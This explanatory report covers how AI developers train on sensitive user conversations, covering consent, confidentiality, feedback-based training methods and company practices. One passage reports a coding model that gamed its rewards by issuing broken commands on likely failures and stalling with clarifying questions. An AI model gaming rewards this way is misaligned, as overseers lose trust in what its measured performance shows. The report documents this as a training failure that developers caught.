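# Training AI Models on Sensitive User Conversations: Consent, Confidentiality and the Alternatives

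## Which conversations are at issue, and what makes them sensitive?

A deployment conversation is an exchange between a real user and a released AI system, not one that a developer stages for training. Companies that make chatbots hold enormous numbers of these conversations and use some of them to improve their models. Many are about recipes or spreadsheets, but in others people want help with a diagnosis, a divorce or a wish to die.

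A language model first learns from a large body of text. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model answers, including how warm it is and how readily it sends someone with chest pain to a hospital. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Developers can also use preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. They can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers as people would, and then use those scores to guide the chatbot's training.

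More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve its default model's handling of psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, which is the form of data that supervised fine-tuning needs. Some rated answers from different models, and a developer can turn such ratings into preference pairs. OpenAI also looked at data from real conversations to learn where the risks arose. Training on deployment conversations goes further, because it uses the user's own words, or the user's reaction to an answer, in place of the clinician's work.

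### An invented conversation

Someone might write to a general-purpose chatbot: "I'm nine weeks pregnant and I take lithium for bipolar disorder. Should I stop? My sister came off hers when she was pregnant and ended up in hospital. I'm a nurse in a town of 8,000 where everyone knows everyone. Do I have to tell my employer?"

The chatbot advises her not to stop taking lithium on her own, because stopping suddenly can bring on a relapse. It suggests that she call her prescriber this week, since lithium carries some risk to the fetus and blood levels of the drug tend to fall as a pregnancy advances. It also recommends telling her employer about the pregnancy early. She writes back, "No, I meant the lithium. Do I have to tell them about the lithium?" The chatbot replies that the rules depend on where she lives, and that a licensing board may ask separately about conditions that affect her work.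 She thanks the chatbot and closes the app.

Her messages mention a diagnosis, a drug, a pregnancy, an occupation and the size of a town. A colleague who read all five details would probably know who wrote the messages, even though they contain no name, address or date of birth. They also include part of the medical history of her sister, who may never have opened the app.

### Three settings

The nurse used a general chatbot, so the relevant agreement is between her and the company that runs it. Users in the United States can now connect their medical records to ChatGPT, and OpenAI promises in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that neither the records nor the conversations that use them will train its foundation models, whatever the user's training setting. Health conversations that use no connected data follow that setting. The nurse connected nothing, so her conversation can be used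 for training unless she has switched training off.

The line matters because people do not sort their conversations by topic. OpenAI had earlier given a limited group of users a separate space for health questions, and more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. A conversation about planning meals, for example, becomes a medical one when the user mentions an allergy in passing.

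If the nurse types the same words into an assistant that her clinic offers to its patients, the care provider running it owes her confidentiality. The software company behind the assistant handles her words on the provider's behalf, so whether it may train on them no longer depends only on what she clicked. A product's name doesn't reliably show whether a care provider runs it. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* reports that there were some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store, and Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told its reporters that "therapy" is not a legally protected term in the United States. One of the apps offers "therapy chat" under its name, but its privacy policy says it provides no diagnosis or treatment. An app like that, with no clinician responsible for the user, is closer to a general chatbot than to a clinic.

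In the remaining setting, the nurse types nothing. She talks to her psychiatrist while the psychiatrist's software listens. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives a real example from Miles City, Montana, a town of 8,400, where the family physician Margie Albers drafts her visit notes with an AI scribe built on OpenAI's models. It also cites an American Medical Association finding that 21% of US physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes in 2024, up eight percentage points from the year before. Vendors have since moved beyond note-taking. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate a care organization's software for its staff. The same situation arises when a lawyer pastes a client's letter into a chatbot or a therapist asks one to summarize a session. In all these cases, the professional or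 the employer accepted the terms of use, and the patient or client may not know that those terms exist.

This split between the person who agrees and the person discussed is clearest with professional tools, but it also occurs with general chatbots. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. Nearly one in five dealt with personal symptoms or conditions, and one in seven of those concerned somebody else, such as a child, parent or partner. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 people in the United States were sending ChatGPT over 40 million messages each week concerning someone else's healthcare (EconoTimes, *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*, 2026). The estimate counts messages, so the number of people behind them is unknown.

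### How many people, and how much they disclose

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions in January 2026. By July, OpenAI's count had risen to more than 300 million a week. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report that quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry. Health accounted for more than 5% of all messages at the start of the year. These are OpenAI's own figures, and "health and wellness" is a broad category that includes questions about exercise plans as well as tumors.

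Mental health figures depend heavily on what is counted. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap among the groups. OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to detect and that its estimates might change significantly.

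Far more users rely on chatbots for everyday mental health support than turn to them in a crisis. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that OpenAI engineers had estimated that 5% to 10% of users rely on ChatGPT for mental health support. The figure is second-hand, but polling by the health policy organization KFF makes it plausible. About three in ten Americans aged 18 to 29 told KFF that they had turned to a chatbot for mental or emotional advice in the past year. None of these counts covers legal questions. The closest figure is OpenAI's estimate of 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, some of them about claims and denials.

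What people ask about is a separate matter from how much they reveal, which for a long time outsiders could study only in public collections. The best known is WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to publication. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in it, although users had needed no account or name to take part. WildChat's creators had already run software to remove names and email addresses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that sensitive details remained, and that the creators removed more after researchers alerted them.

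Better evidence now comes from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were paid to share their complete ChatGPT histories. Three papers draw on this same group, so their results do not independently confirm one another. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. The median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

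The other two papers give different figures for health, and much of the gap probably comes from what each pair of researchers measured. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, sorted conversations by topic and classed between 5.4% (in Pakistan) and 11.6% (in Brazil) as being about health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked for personal health data anywhere in a conversation, from HIV status to sleep habits, and found it in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations. They rated only 3.62% of conversations as high or extreme privacy risk, the levels that involve a stigmatized condition, a direct identifier or a precise location.

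All of these percentages depend on classifications made by language models. The donors were also unusual. In the sample that Zaman and Hoque analyzed, two-thirds were men and about three-quarters were under 35. People with a lot to hide may well have declined to donate their histories, in which case the figures are too low.

Zaman and Hoque explain sensitivity using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy suffers when information flows beyond the social context it was meant for. The nurse's psychiatrist ought to know about the lithium, but if her ward manager finds out, her privacy has suffered, though the fact itself is the same. On this account, a conversation's sensitivity depends on where it goes as well as what is in it. Users often guess wrong about where their conversations go. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries facts from one chat into the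 same user's later ones and is distinct from training, had saved over 95% of its entries in the donated histories without any explicit request.

### Three separate risks

Arguments about training on such conversations tend to run three complaints together.

One is use without valid consent. A developer can wrong the nurse by using her messages for a purpose she did not knowingly accept, even if no human reads them and nothing leaks. Her sister's case is harder, since nobody asked the sister, and the nurse could not have consented for her through any account setting.

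A separate complaint is that confidential material could reach the wrong person, such as a reviewer at the company, a hacker, an opposing lawyer, or a stranger whose chatbot repeats text it memorized in training. Valid consent does not prevent this, and a stored log can be exposed even if no model is trained on it. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to retain ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence in a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times*. Lubbe and Epstein (2025), in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy*, worried that such archives could harm survivors of sexual assault. They argued that a therapist's notes carry legal privilege and a chatbot transcript does not, so a survivor's first uncertain question about whether an event counted as assault could be used against her in court. Their scenario is a prediction, not a reported case, but it shows why a promise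 not to train on a conversation is not enough to keep it confidential.

Distributional risk concerns groups more than individuals. One part of it is that the sample may be skewed, because a model can learn only from users whose conversations the developer holds and is free to use. If women in the nurse's position mostly switch training off, the model will see few conversations like hers. The other part is an unequal spread of harms and benefits. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model grade ChatGPT's health answers, it rated 20.6% of health conversations in Nigeria and 26.3% in Pakistan as high-risk. They then gave the grader what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe were now rated unsafe for the person asking. The grader was not a clinician, and the ratings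 measure risk, not injury. Still, the pattern makes sense, because generic advice fails people with unusual circumstances, such as a pregnant woman on lithium.

The benefits may be just as uneven. In KFF's poll, adults without health insurance reported turning to AI for mental health at roughly twice the rate of those who had it. People with little access to a professional have the most to gain from a chatbot that handles their problems well, and they may also confide the most in it. Reducing the other two risks can therefore increase distributional risk. If a developer drops every conversation that mentions a psychiatric drug, the nurse is safer from exposure, but the model has less training data to help it respond to the next patient who asks whether to stop her lithium.

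## How does a conversation become a training signal?

A developer can't tell from the log of the nurse's conversation alone whether the chatbot answered her well, so it needs a judgment of the answers. That judgment can come from a button she presses, what she types next, a reward model that scores newly generated answers to her question, or a paid reviewer who reads the chat. These sources differ in how much of her text the developer has to keep and in who or what reads it.

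### Pressing a button

The simplest form of feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to an OpenAI account quoted by Willison (2025), the company used such ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal for the 2025 update that left GPT-4o too eager to agree with people. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

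A rating is only useful with the text it refers to, so the developer has to keep the rated answer and the messages that led up to it. If the nurse gives a thumbs-down to the advice about her employer, the stored example includes the lithium, her sister's hospital stay and the town of 8,000. Training software can process the text and the rating together without anyone at the company reading them.

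A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, but a preference pair requires two. A developer can use KTO, a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, or ask users to compare two answers. The public website Chatbot Arena, for example, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks which they prefer.

### Typing the next message

Without pressing any button, the nurse told the chatbot, "No, I meant the lithium." Her correction is implicit feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces a training method based on such feedback, called reinforcement learning from human interaction. In reinforcement learning, a model adjusts to rewards or preferences instead of copying examples. The researchers drew their data from WildChat, which holds over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

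Jin and colleagues first used GPT-4o to compare each follow-up message with the user's opening request and assign it to one of four types. Opening requests made up 27.07% of all user messages, and another 40.40% made a new request. In 26.51%, the user tried again for the same thing and said or implied what was missing, which the researchers call a re-attempt with feedback. A further 4.77% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, re-attempts with feedback accounted for 83.15% of user messages.

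The 26.51% figure includes some doubtful cases. In one published example, a user asks what it means to wear a hood in an invented world, then asks how that world's social classes interpret it. GPT-4o classified the second question as feedback on the first answer, but the user could just as well have been curious.

Praise is rare because satisfied people tend to leave, and it can mislead. The nurse thanked the chatbot after it had told her little more than that the rules depend on where she lives. A sorting model would probably count her thanks as praise, and a developer who trained on it would reward a vague answer.

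### From complaint to preference pair

Suppose she had complained instead: "That's too vague. What can they actually ask me?" In Meta's method, a model uses her complaint to revise its earlier answer. The revision might explain that a US employer can generally ask about an employee's medication only for a job-related reason, and suggest that she read the exact wording of the health questions on her license renewal form. The method then pairs the two answers, labeling the revision as preferred and the vague answer as rejected.

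The developer instructs the rewriting model not to mention the feedback, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. A reward model then scores both versions, and the developer discards any rewrite that scores below the original. The finished pair leaves out the nurse's complaint, because it came after the answer, but still contains her diagnosis, her pregnancy and her sister's history, because they are in the messages the answer has to respond to.

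In the next step, a model reads the messages that one user has sent across several conversations and lists up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. Jin and colleagues call this list a persona. The nurse's might include "wants specific answers" and "is comfortable with clinical terms." The instructions cover only preferences, but the second point hints at her job. To write the list, the developer has to link her conversations and give them all to a single reader, even if that reader is software. A person may mention her illness in March, her town in June and her employer in September, and the persona step brings all three together. Jin and colleagues kept only users with at least three conversations, so that there was enough history to work from.

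Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with the persona added to the prompt. Jin and colleagues state the formula as a quantity to maximize. With a minus sign in front, it becomes a loss to minimize. It is easiest to read in two steps. The first measures how far training has shifted the model toward or away from an answer $y$:

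$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,p) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,p)$$

The second compares that shift for the two answers in a pair:

$$\text{Loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-))\big)\big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta(y)$ | The change in the log-probability of answer $y$ since training began | Higher for the specific answer than for the vague one, if training works |
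| $x$ | The conversation up to the answer | Her messages and the chatbot's earlier replies |
| $p$ | The user's persona | "Wants specific answers," and so on |
| $y^+$ | The preferred answer | The rewrite about job-related reasons |
| $y^-$ | The rejected answer | "It depends on where you live" |
| $\pi_\theta$ | The model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$; it gives each answer a probability | The chatbot that is learning |
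| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | A frozen copy of the model from before training | The chatbot as it was |
| $\beta$ | A number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to the pair | The same for every user |
| $\sigma$ | A function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 | The same for every user |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over all users and examples | Her pair is one among thousands |

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both shifts are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the specific answer and halves that of the vague one, the difference between the two shifts is about 1.39. With $\beta$ set to 0.1 for illustration, the loss falls to about 0.626. Training continues to lower the loss across all the pairs, while the comparison with the frozen copy keeps the model from changing too much.

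### Real prompts, new answers

Many users never comment on an answer. For them, Jin and colleagues use only the request, the surrounding conversation and the persona. The model writes 64 new answers to the request, and a reward model scores them all using the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the training pair.

The rewriting experiment also replaced the original answers, which weakens the evidence a little. Jin and colleagues were training Meta's Llama model and did not want to train it on ChatGPT's output, so they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write the assistant's side. They therefore used complaints about ChatGPT's answers to revise Llama answers that the users had never seen.

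Several comparisons show which ingredient produced the gains. The first column of figures below covers held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 played the user and chose between the new answer and ChatGPT's original. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are standard tests of instruction following, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

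| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildChat users, win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| New answers, reward model without persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| New answers, reward model with persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

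The best-known figure from this work is 77.9%, but the persona contributed less than one point of it, since a reward model given no information about the users reached 77.0%. The users' complaints also added almost nothing on these general tests (35.2% against 34.7%). These results give a developer that wants only a generally better chatbot little reason to assemble anyone's history. Both the persona and the complaints matter more when the test concerns the same users. On a separate measure of how well answers suited the individual, the persona raised the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%. However, the o3 judge had inferred each individual's preferences from that person's history, so the gain partly reflects two models inferring the same preferences from the same messages. Ten human participants also preferred the trained models to untrained Llama in more than 72% of comparisons, which confirms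 that the training helped but does not isolate the persona's share.

Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8. The users in that experiment were simulated. The team took 10,000 flawed solutions to math problems, in which human annotators had already marked the wrong steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Comments generated this way always identify where the mistake is. The nurse can tell that an answer is vague, but she might well thank the chatbot for a wrong lithium blood level because she didn't notice the error.

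### How good is the feedback?

When Meta's team trained on feedback-guided rewrites without first filtering out poor pairs, the gain on the WildChat users' requests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The reward models that do the filtering have their own biases, so the chatbot learns only from user feedback that fits those biases.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that a model can struggle to identify feedback in the first place. They labeled 109 conversations by hand, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 35.9% of the messages they had marked as feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61.1% were actually feedback. Praise was the least trustworthy kind. It tended to follow slightly more toxic requests than average, and in the examples they read, the researchers found people praising the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused.

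Liu and colleagues then tested whether using the content of users' complaints produces better training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, one using both the request and the complaint and the other using only the request, and fine-tuned small models on each set. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, when trained on the answers that used the complaints, and 6.38 when trained on those that did not. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. Its WildBench score before this training was 26.0, so training on the answers that used complaints made it worse on that benchmark. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state explicitly what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes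 may follow plain instructions less closely.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that AI judges miss improvements made using user feedback. In its experiment, models revised 1,000 answers that real users had complained about. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it could read the complaint and in 70% when it could not. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. An AI judge that could not see the complaint then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one that used the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge picked the corrected answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. If such judges can't recognize a real improvement, benchmarks that rely on them, including MT-Bench and WildBench, may undervalue feedback.

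I would not count this as a full rebuttal, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised answers, not models trained on them. They also used another model to classify whether each problem was fixed, and its labels for the real complaints agreed only weakly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their study establishes fairly well that a complaint holds information about what this user wanted, but it is harder to say whether that information improves answers for the next user.

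One user's feedback often should not change the answers other people get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify real feedback, and it labeled only 47.9% as applicable to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training on that correction teaches the chatbot to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The nurse's complaint about vagueness would probably apply to everyone who asks her question, but a request to skip the basics because she works on a ward would not. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes a way to learn each change together with the conditions under which it applies, since a single message may call for several changes or give no reliable basis for any.

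### Learning while people use the product

All these experiments used logs that were months or years old. The next step is to shorten the gap between a user's reaction and the change in the model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) does this without sorting, rewriting or a reward model. The model computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in its own answer twice, with and without the user's next message in its context, and compares the two. Suppose "depends" had a probability of 0.3 in the answer to the nurse, and this drops to 0.1 when her complaint is included. The logarithm of 0.1/0.3 is about −1.1, so training makes the word less likely in that position. If she had asked for a soup recipe instead, the two probabilities would hardly differ and the model would barely change.

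Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier team had selected for signs of feedback. One model's AlpacaEval win rate rose modestly, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7%. The method adapts much faster to individuals. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior. The method needs the user's messages exactly as written, but no human has to read them.

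The coding tool company Cursor already runs such a loop on its customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor releases a version of its model, collects billions of tokens from people's work with it, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs checks before releasing it again. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the customer's code, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

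The model also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued a broken command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the rewards. A health chatbot trained in a similar way could learn to answer every hard question with "ask your doctor." This would be harder for its developer to spot, because Cursor can check whether an edit is still there an hour later, whereas the nurse's chatbot gets no report on what happened with her lithium.

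A conversation can also update a user's own adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the shared model. *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines how much computation this takes when the server that has just answered the user also performs the update. That server has already processed the prompt and can reuse part of that work, whereas a separate training pipeline would have to process the exchange again from a text log. Updating the adapter on the same server could in principle reduce the need to store transcripts, although the adapter's weights would still retain whatever it learned about the user.

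### Paying someone to read the chat

Users may enjoy flattery, so a developer that worries about it can't rely on them to report it and needs someone else to judge the replies. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by 404 Media in September 2026, that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT users' prompts and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. The material could include whole conversations. Internal documents that 404 Media saw showed contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

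These contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before a prompt reaches them. It uses a model called Privacy Filter to do this, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a summary of the user's saved memories can appear above the prompt, sometimes with what the person has used ChatGPT for before and what part of the world they may live in. This could put facts from the nurse's other chats beside her question about lithium, much as Meta's persona step does, except that here a person reads them.

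One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing their conversations. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after the article was published.

The account is based on leaked documents, prompts that 404 Media saw, and people with access to the work. OpenAI's reply confirms the part that matters most for privacy. The account does not establish how many conversations reviewers read or how much their ratings improve the model. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has fired several contractors for using AI to do their training work, which is some reason to doubt the quality of the ratings. Any contractor who did this by pasting a real chat into an outside chatbot would also have shared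 that chat with another company.

Other companies besides OpenAI also use human review. A year earlier, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots had told *Business Insider* they saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They also said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does this for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and it first removes account identifiers, which would leave the text of the nurse's message unchanged.

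## Who trains on medical, legal and therapy conversations today?

General chatbot companies receive sensitive conversations among many other kinds, but Talkspace, a US company that connects patients with therapists by text, audio and video, receives almost only sensitive ones. It keeps them in an archive that held 8 billion words, 140 million messages and 6.2 million assessments, its chief executive, Jon Cohen, told an investment conference in 2025, according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court*.

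Outsiders can compare what a company like this tells the public with what its terms allow, but they almost never see the training data. Reporters and plaintiffs have uncovered a few of the missing details.

### Talkspace and Tee

In June 2026 Talkspace launched Tee, a chatbot that it calls a mental health guide for adults. In the launch announcement, Talkspace described Tee as a fine-tuned language model but did not say what data it used. According to an article published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in August and based on an interview with Cohen, Talkspace built Tee on some 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. It is unclear what counts as a piece, so the figure is little help in estimating how many patients' words went into Tee.

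According to the same article, the data were anonymized and came from users who had consented to share them. Talkspace's terms suggest that this consent was minimal. Its *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025) allows the company to de-identify patients' health information by removing or altering details so that nobody can reasonably link it to a person. Unless it has agreed otherwise, the company may then use the result for any purpose "without your further authorization or consent." The listed examples include developing AI tools. Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2025) also reserves the right to use chat transcripts to build new products and asks anyone uncomfortable with the company's practices not to use the service.

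If the nurse had written to a Talkspace therapist about her lithium under these terms, signing up for therapy would have counted as her consent. Proof News noted that the policy lets European Union residents opt out of some processing but gives Americans no similar choice, although they can ask Talkspace to delete their data.

Talkspace described its use of patients' words more narrowly in 2022. When three US senators asked whether it let technology companies use patient data, its chief legal officer replied that "all data related to their treatment is strictly used for therapeutic purposes." Talkspace could argue that a mental health chatbot serves a therapeutic purpose, but Cohen himself says that Tee is neither therapy nor a clinician.

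Conversations with Tee give Talkspace a new collection of transcripts. Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which applied to Tee at its launch, allowed the company to use them to develop new products. The November revision, Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), describes contracts that bar Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply some supporting functions, from training on users' information. Those contracts don't restrict Talkspace, whose models write Tee's replies.

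Talkspace has also softened its privacy claims. In June, it told visitors to Tee's product page, *A private place to talk about anything, at any time*, that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protected their chats as it would a talk with a doctor. By August, it claimed only that it had designed the chats to comply with HIPAA. Universal Health Services, a hospital company, has since bought Talkspace for about $835 million, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*, so the archive now has an owner that patients did not choose when they accepted Talkspace's terms.

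### Ash and Lyra

Slingshot AI, which has raised $93 million and launched the chatbot Ash in 2025, reveals less about its training data than Talkspace, which names its own patients as the source. The health news site ClearHealthCosts quotes Slingshot's claim that it trained Ash on a large set of "proprietary expert data." That could mean transcripts of real sessions, sessions role-played by therapists, or answers clinicians wrote for training, and patients' consent is at issue only in the first case. Slingshot also says on its site that Ash "learns from everything you say," which might mean that Ash remembers each user, that Slingshot trains on the chats, or both.

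Frederic Reamer, an emeritus professor of social work who has written a book on AI in behavioral health, told ClearHealthCosts how he thinks such companies work. They start with large collections of clinical encounters, "allegedly anonymized," and then pay therapists to judge a sample of the model's output. He said he didn't know whether all of them did this, so his account is an informed guess about Ash.

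The evidence on Lyra Health, which provides therapy as an employee benefit, is even thinner. Yesil Science's *AI Chatbots Are Training on Real Therapy Sessions* (2026) reports that Lyra trains models on "curated therapy transcripts," but this short news summary gives no source for the claim and no information about whose sessions they were. Lyra may be using its patients' sessions, or it may be using simulated ones. Another company, Meomind, records therapists working with actors or former patients for its library of simulated sessions.

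### Buying recordings

Real therapy sessions are valuable partly because so few are available. The psychologist Jessica Jackson, who chaired the American Psychological Association's committee on mental health technology, said in WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* that existing data sets do not contain full therapy scripts.

In early 2024, ClearHealthCosts (2024) reported, an anonymous website offered $50 for an audio recording of a therapy session. The recording had to run for at least 45 minutes, with both patient and therapist clearly audible. A Craigslist version of the ad offered only $10, and copies of it appeared in Detroit, Milwaukee, Kansas City, Houston and Atlanta. According to the site, patients in most US states could legally record a conversation without the other person's permission. Unlike in the usual case, the patient consents, but the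 therapist may never find out.

The advertisements disappeared after ClearHealthCosts began asking questions. The buyer had written about research and cheaper mental health care but never mentioned AI. Jackson and her colleagues assumed the recordings were meant to train a language model. That is a reasonable guess, since few other buyers would need complete sessions in bulk, but nobody has identified the buyer or found out how many people sold a recording.

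In an older case, Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit that supports people in crisis by text message, shared anonymized conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had created to sell customer service software. According to OmLumi's *Is your therapy app actually private*, the conversations were used to train conversation models. *Politico* revealed the arrangement in January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it within days.

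Crisis Text Line's terms of service covered the sharing, but someone texting about suicide is in no state to study them, and would hardly expect the conversation to help a company handle complaints. In terms of contextual integrity, the messages had moved from crisis support to customer service. Talkspace has a better defense against that objection, because Tee at least serves people seeking mental health support, but the two cases are much more alike on consent.

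### Software that listens to the visit

AI note-takers give vendors access to spoken conversations between clinicians and patients. The software records a visit, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to check. Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles patient information for a care provider must sign a business associate agreement, and a clause in that agreement often determines whether the conversation can become training data.

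Abridge's *Business Associate Agreement*, the standard contract of one of the leading medical note-takers, permits the company to de-identify patient information. The contract does not mention training, but HIPAA no longer restricts information once it has been properly de-identified, so Abridge could train on it unless another agreement prohibits that. The care provider guarantees that it has obtained any consent the law requires.

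Abridge's *Privacy Policy* refers patients to their provider's privacy notice and states that the company processes their data only on the provider's instructions. If the nurse's psychiatrist used Abridge, the nurse would have to start with the clinic's notice. The answer to her question might be in a contract between the clinic and Abridge that she has no right to see. Abridge also has an app for patients. Under its *Patient Terms of Use Agreement*, Abridge owns de-identified "derivatives" of what patients record and may use them for any lawful business purpose.

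Several lawsuits now concern patient consent, which Abridge leaves to providers to obtain. Jose Saucedo alleges that a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare in San Diego used Abridge to record his appointment in July 2025 without telling him. He found out only by reading his medical notes, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). The notes stated that he had been told of the recording and had consented, and he alleges that Abridge inserted such statements automatically. In his proposed class action, he estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation.

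If that allegation is right, the consent process was circular, because Abridge relied on Sharp to obtain consent while Sharp's record of that consent came from Abridge's software. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes, however, that Abridge offers clinicians a script for asking permission. In April 2026, patients brought a similar suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, which TechTarget reports also used Abridge. In the published accounts, the plaintiffs object to the recording and sharing of their visits, so their suits are not evidence that Abridge trained on those visits.

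### Promises not to train

Several note-taking companies rule out training altogether. Heidi Health promises in its *Privacy Policy* that it uses no patient data to train, develop or improve its AI models, but reserves the right to use de-identified queries from Heidi Evidence, a separate search product, to improve its platform. Scribeberry states that no user data is used to train any language model, and that its supplier agreements prohibit training even on de-identified data. The mention of de-identified data matters because a company that promises to protect only "patient data" may not include de-identified text in that term.

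Blueprint, which sells note-taking software to therapists, shows how much can depend on such definitions. Its privacy and trust page promises that transcripts and session data are never used to train AI, and criticizes competitors that anonymize data and claim ownership of it. Yet Blueprint's *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the company to use de-identified data to improve its services, including "models used as part of the Services." In its customer terms, Blueprint agrees not to train AI models on clinic data "outside the provision of the Services," which leaves room for training as part of providing them.

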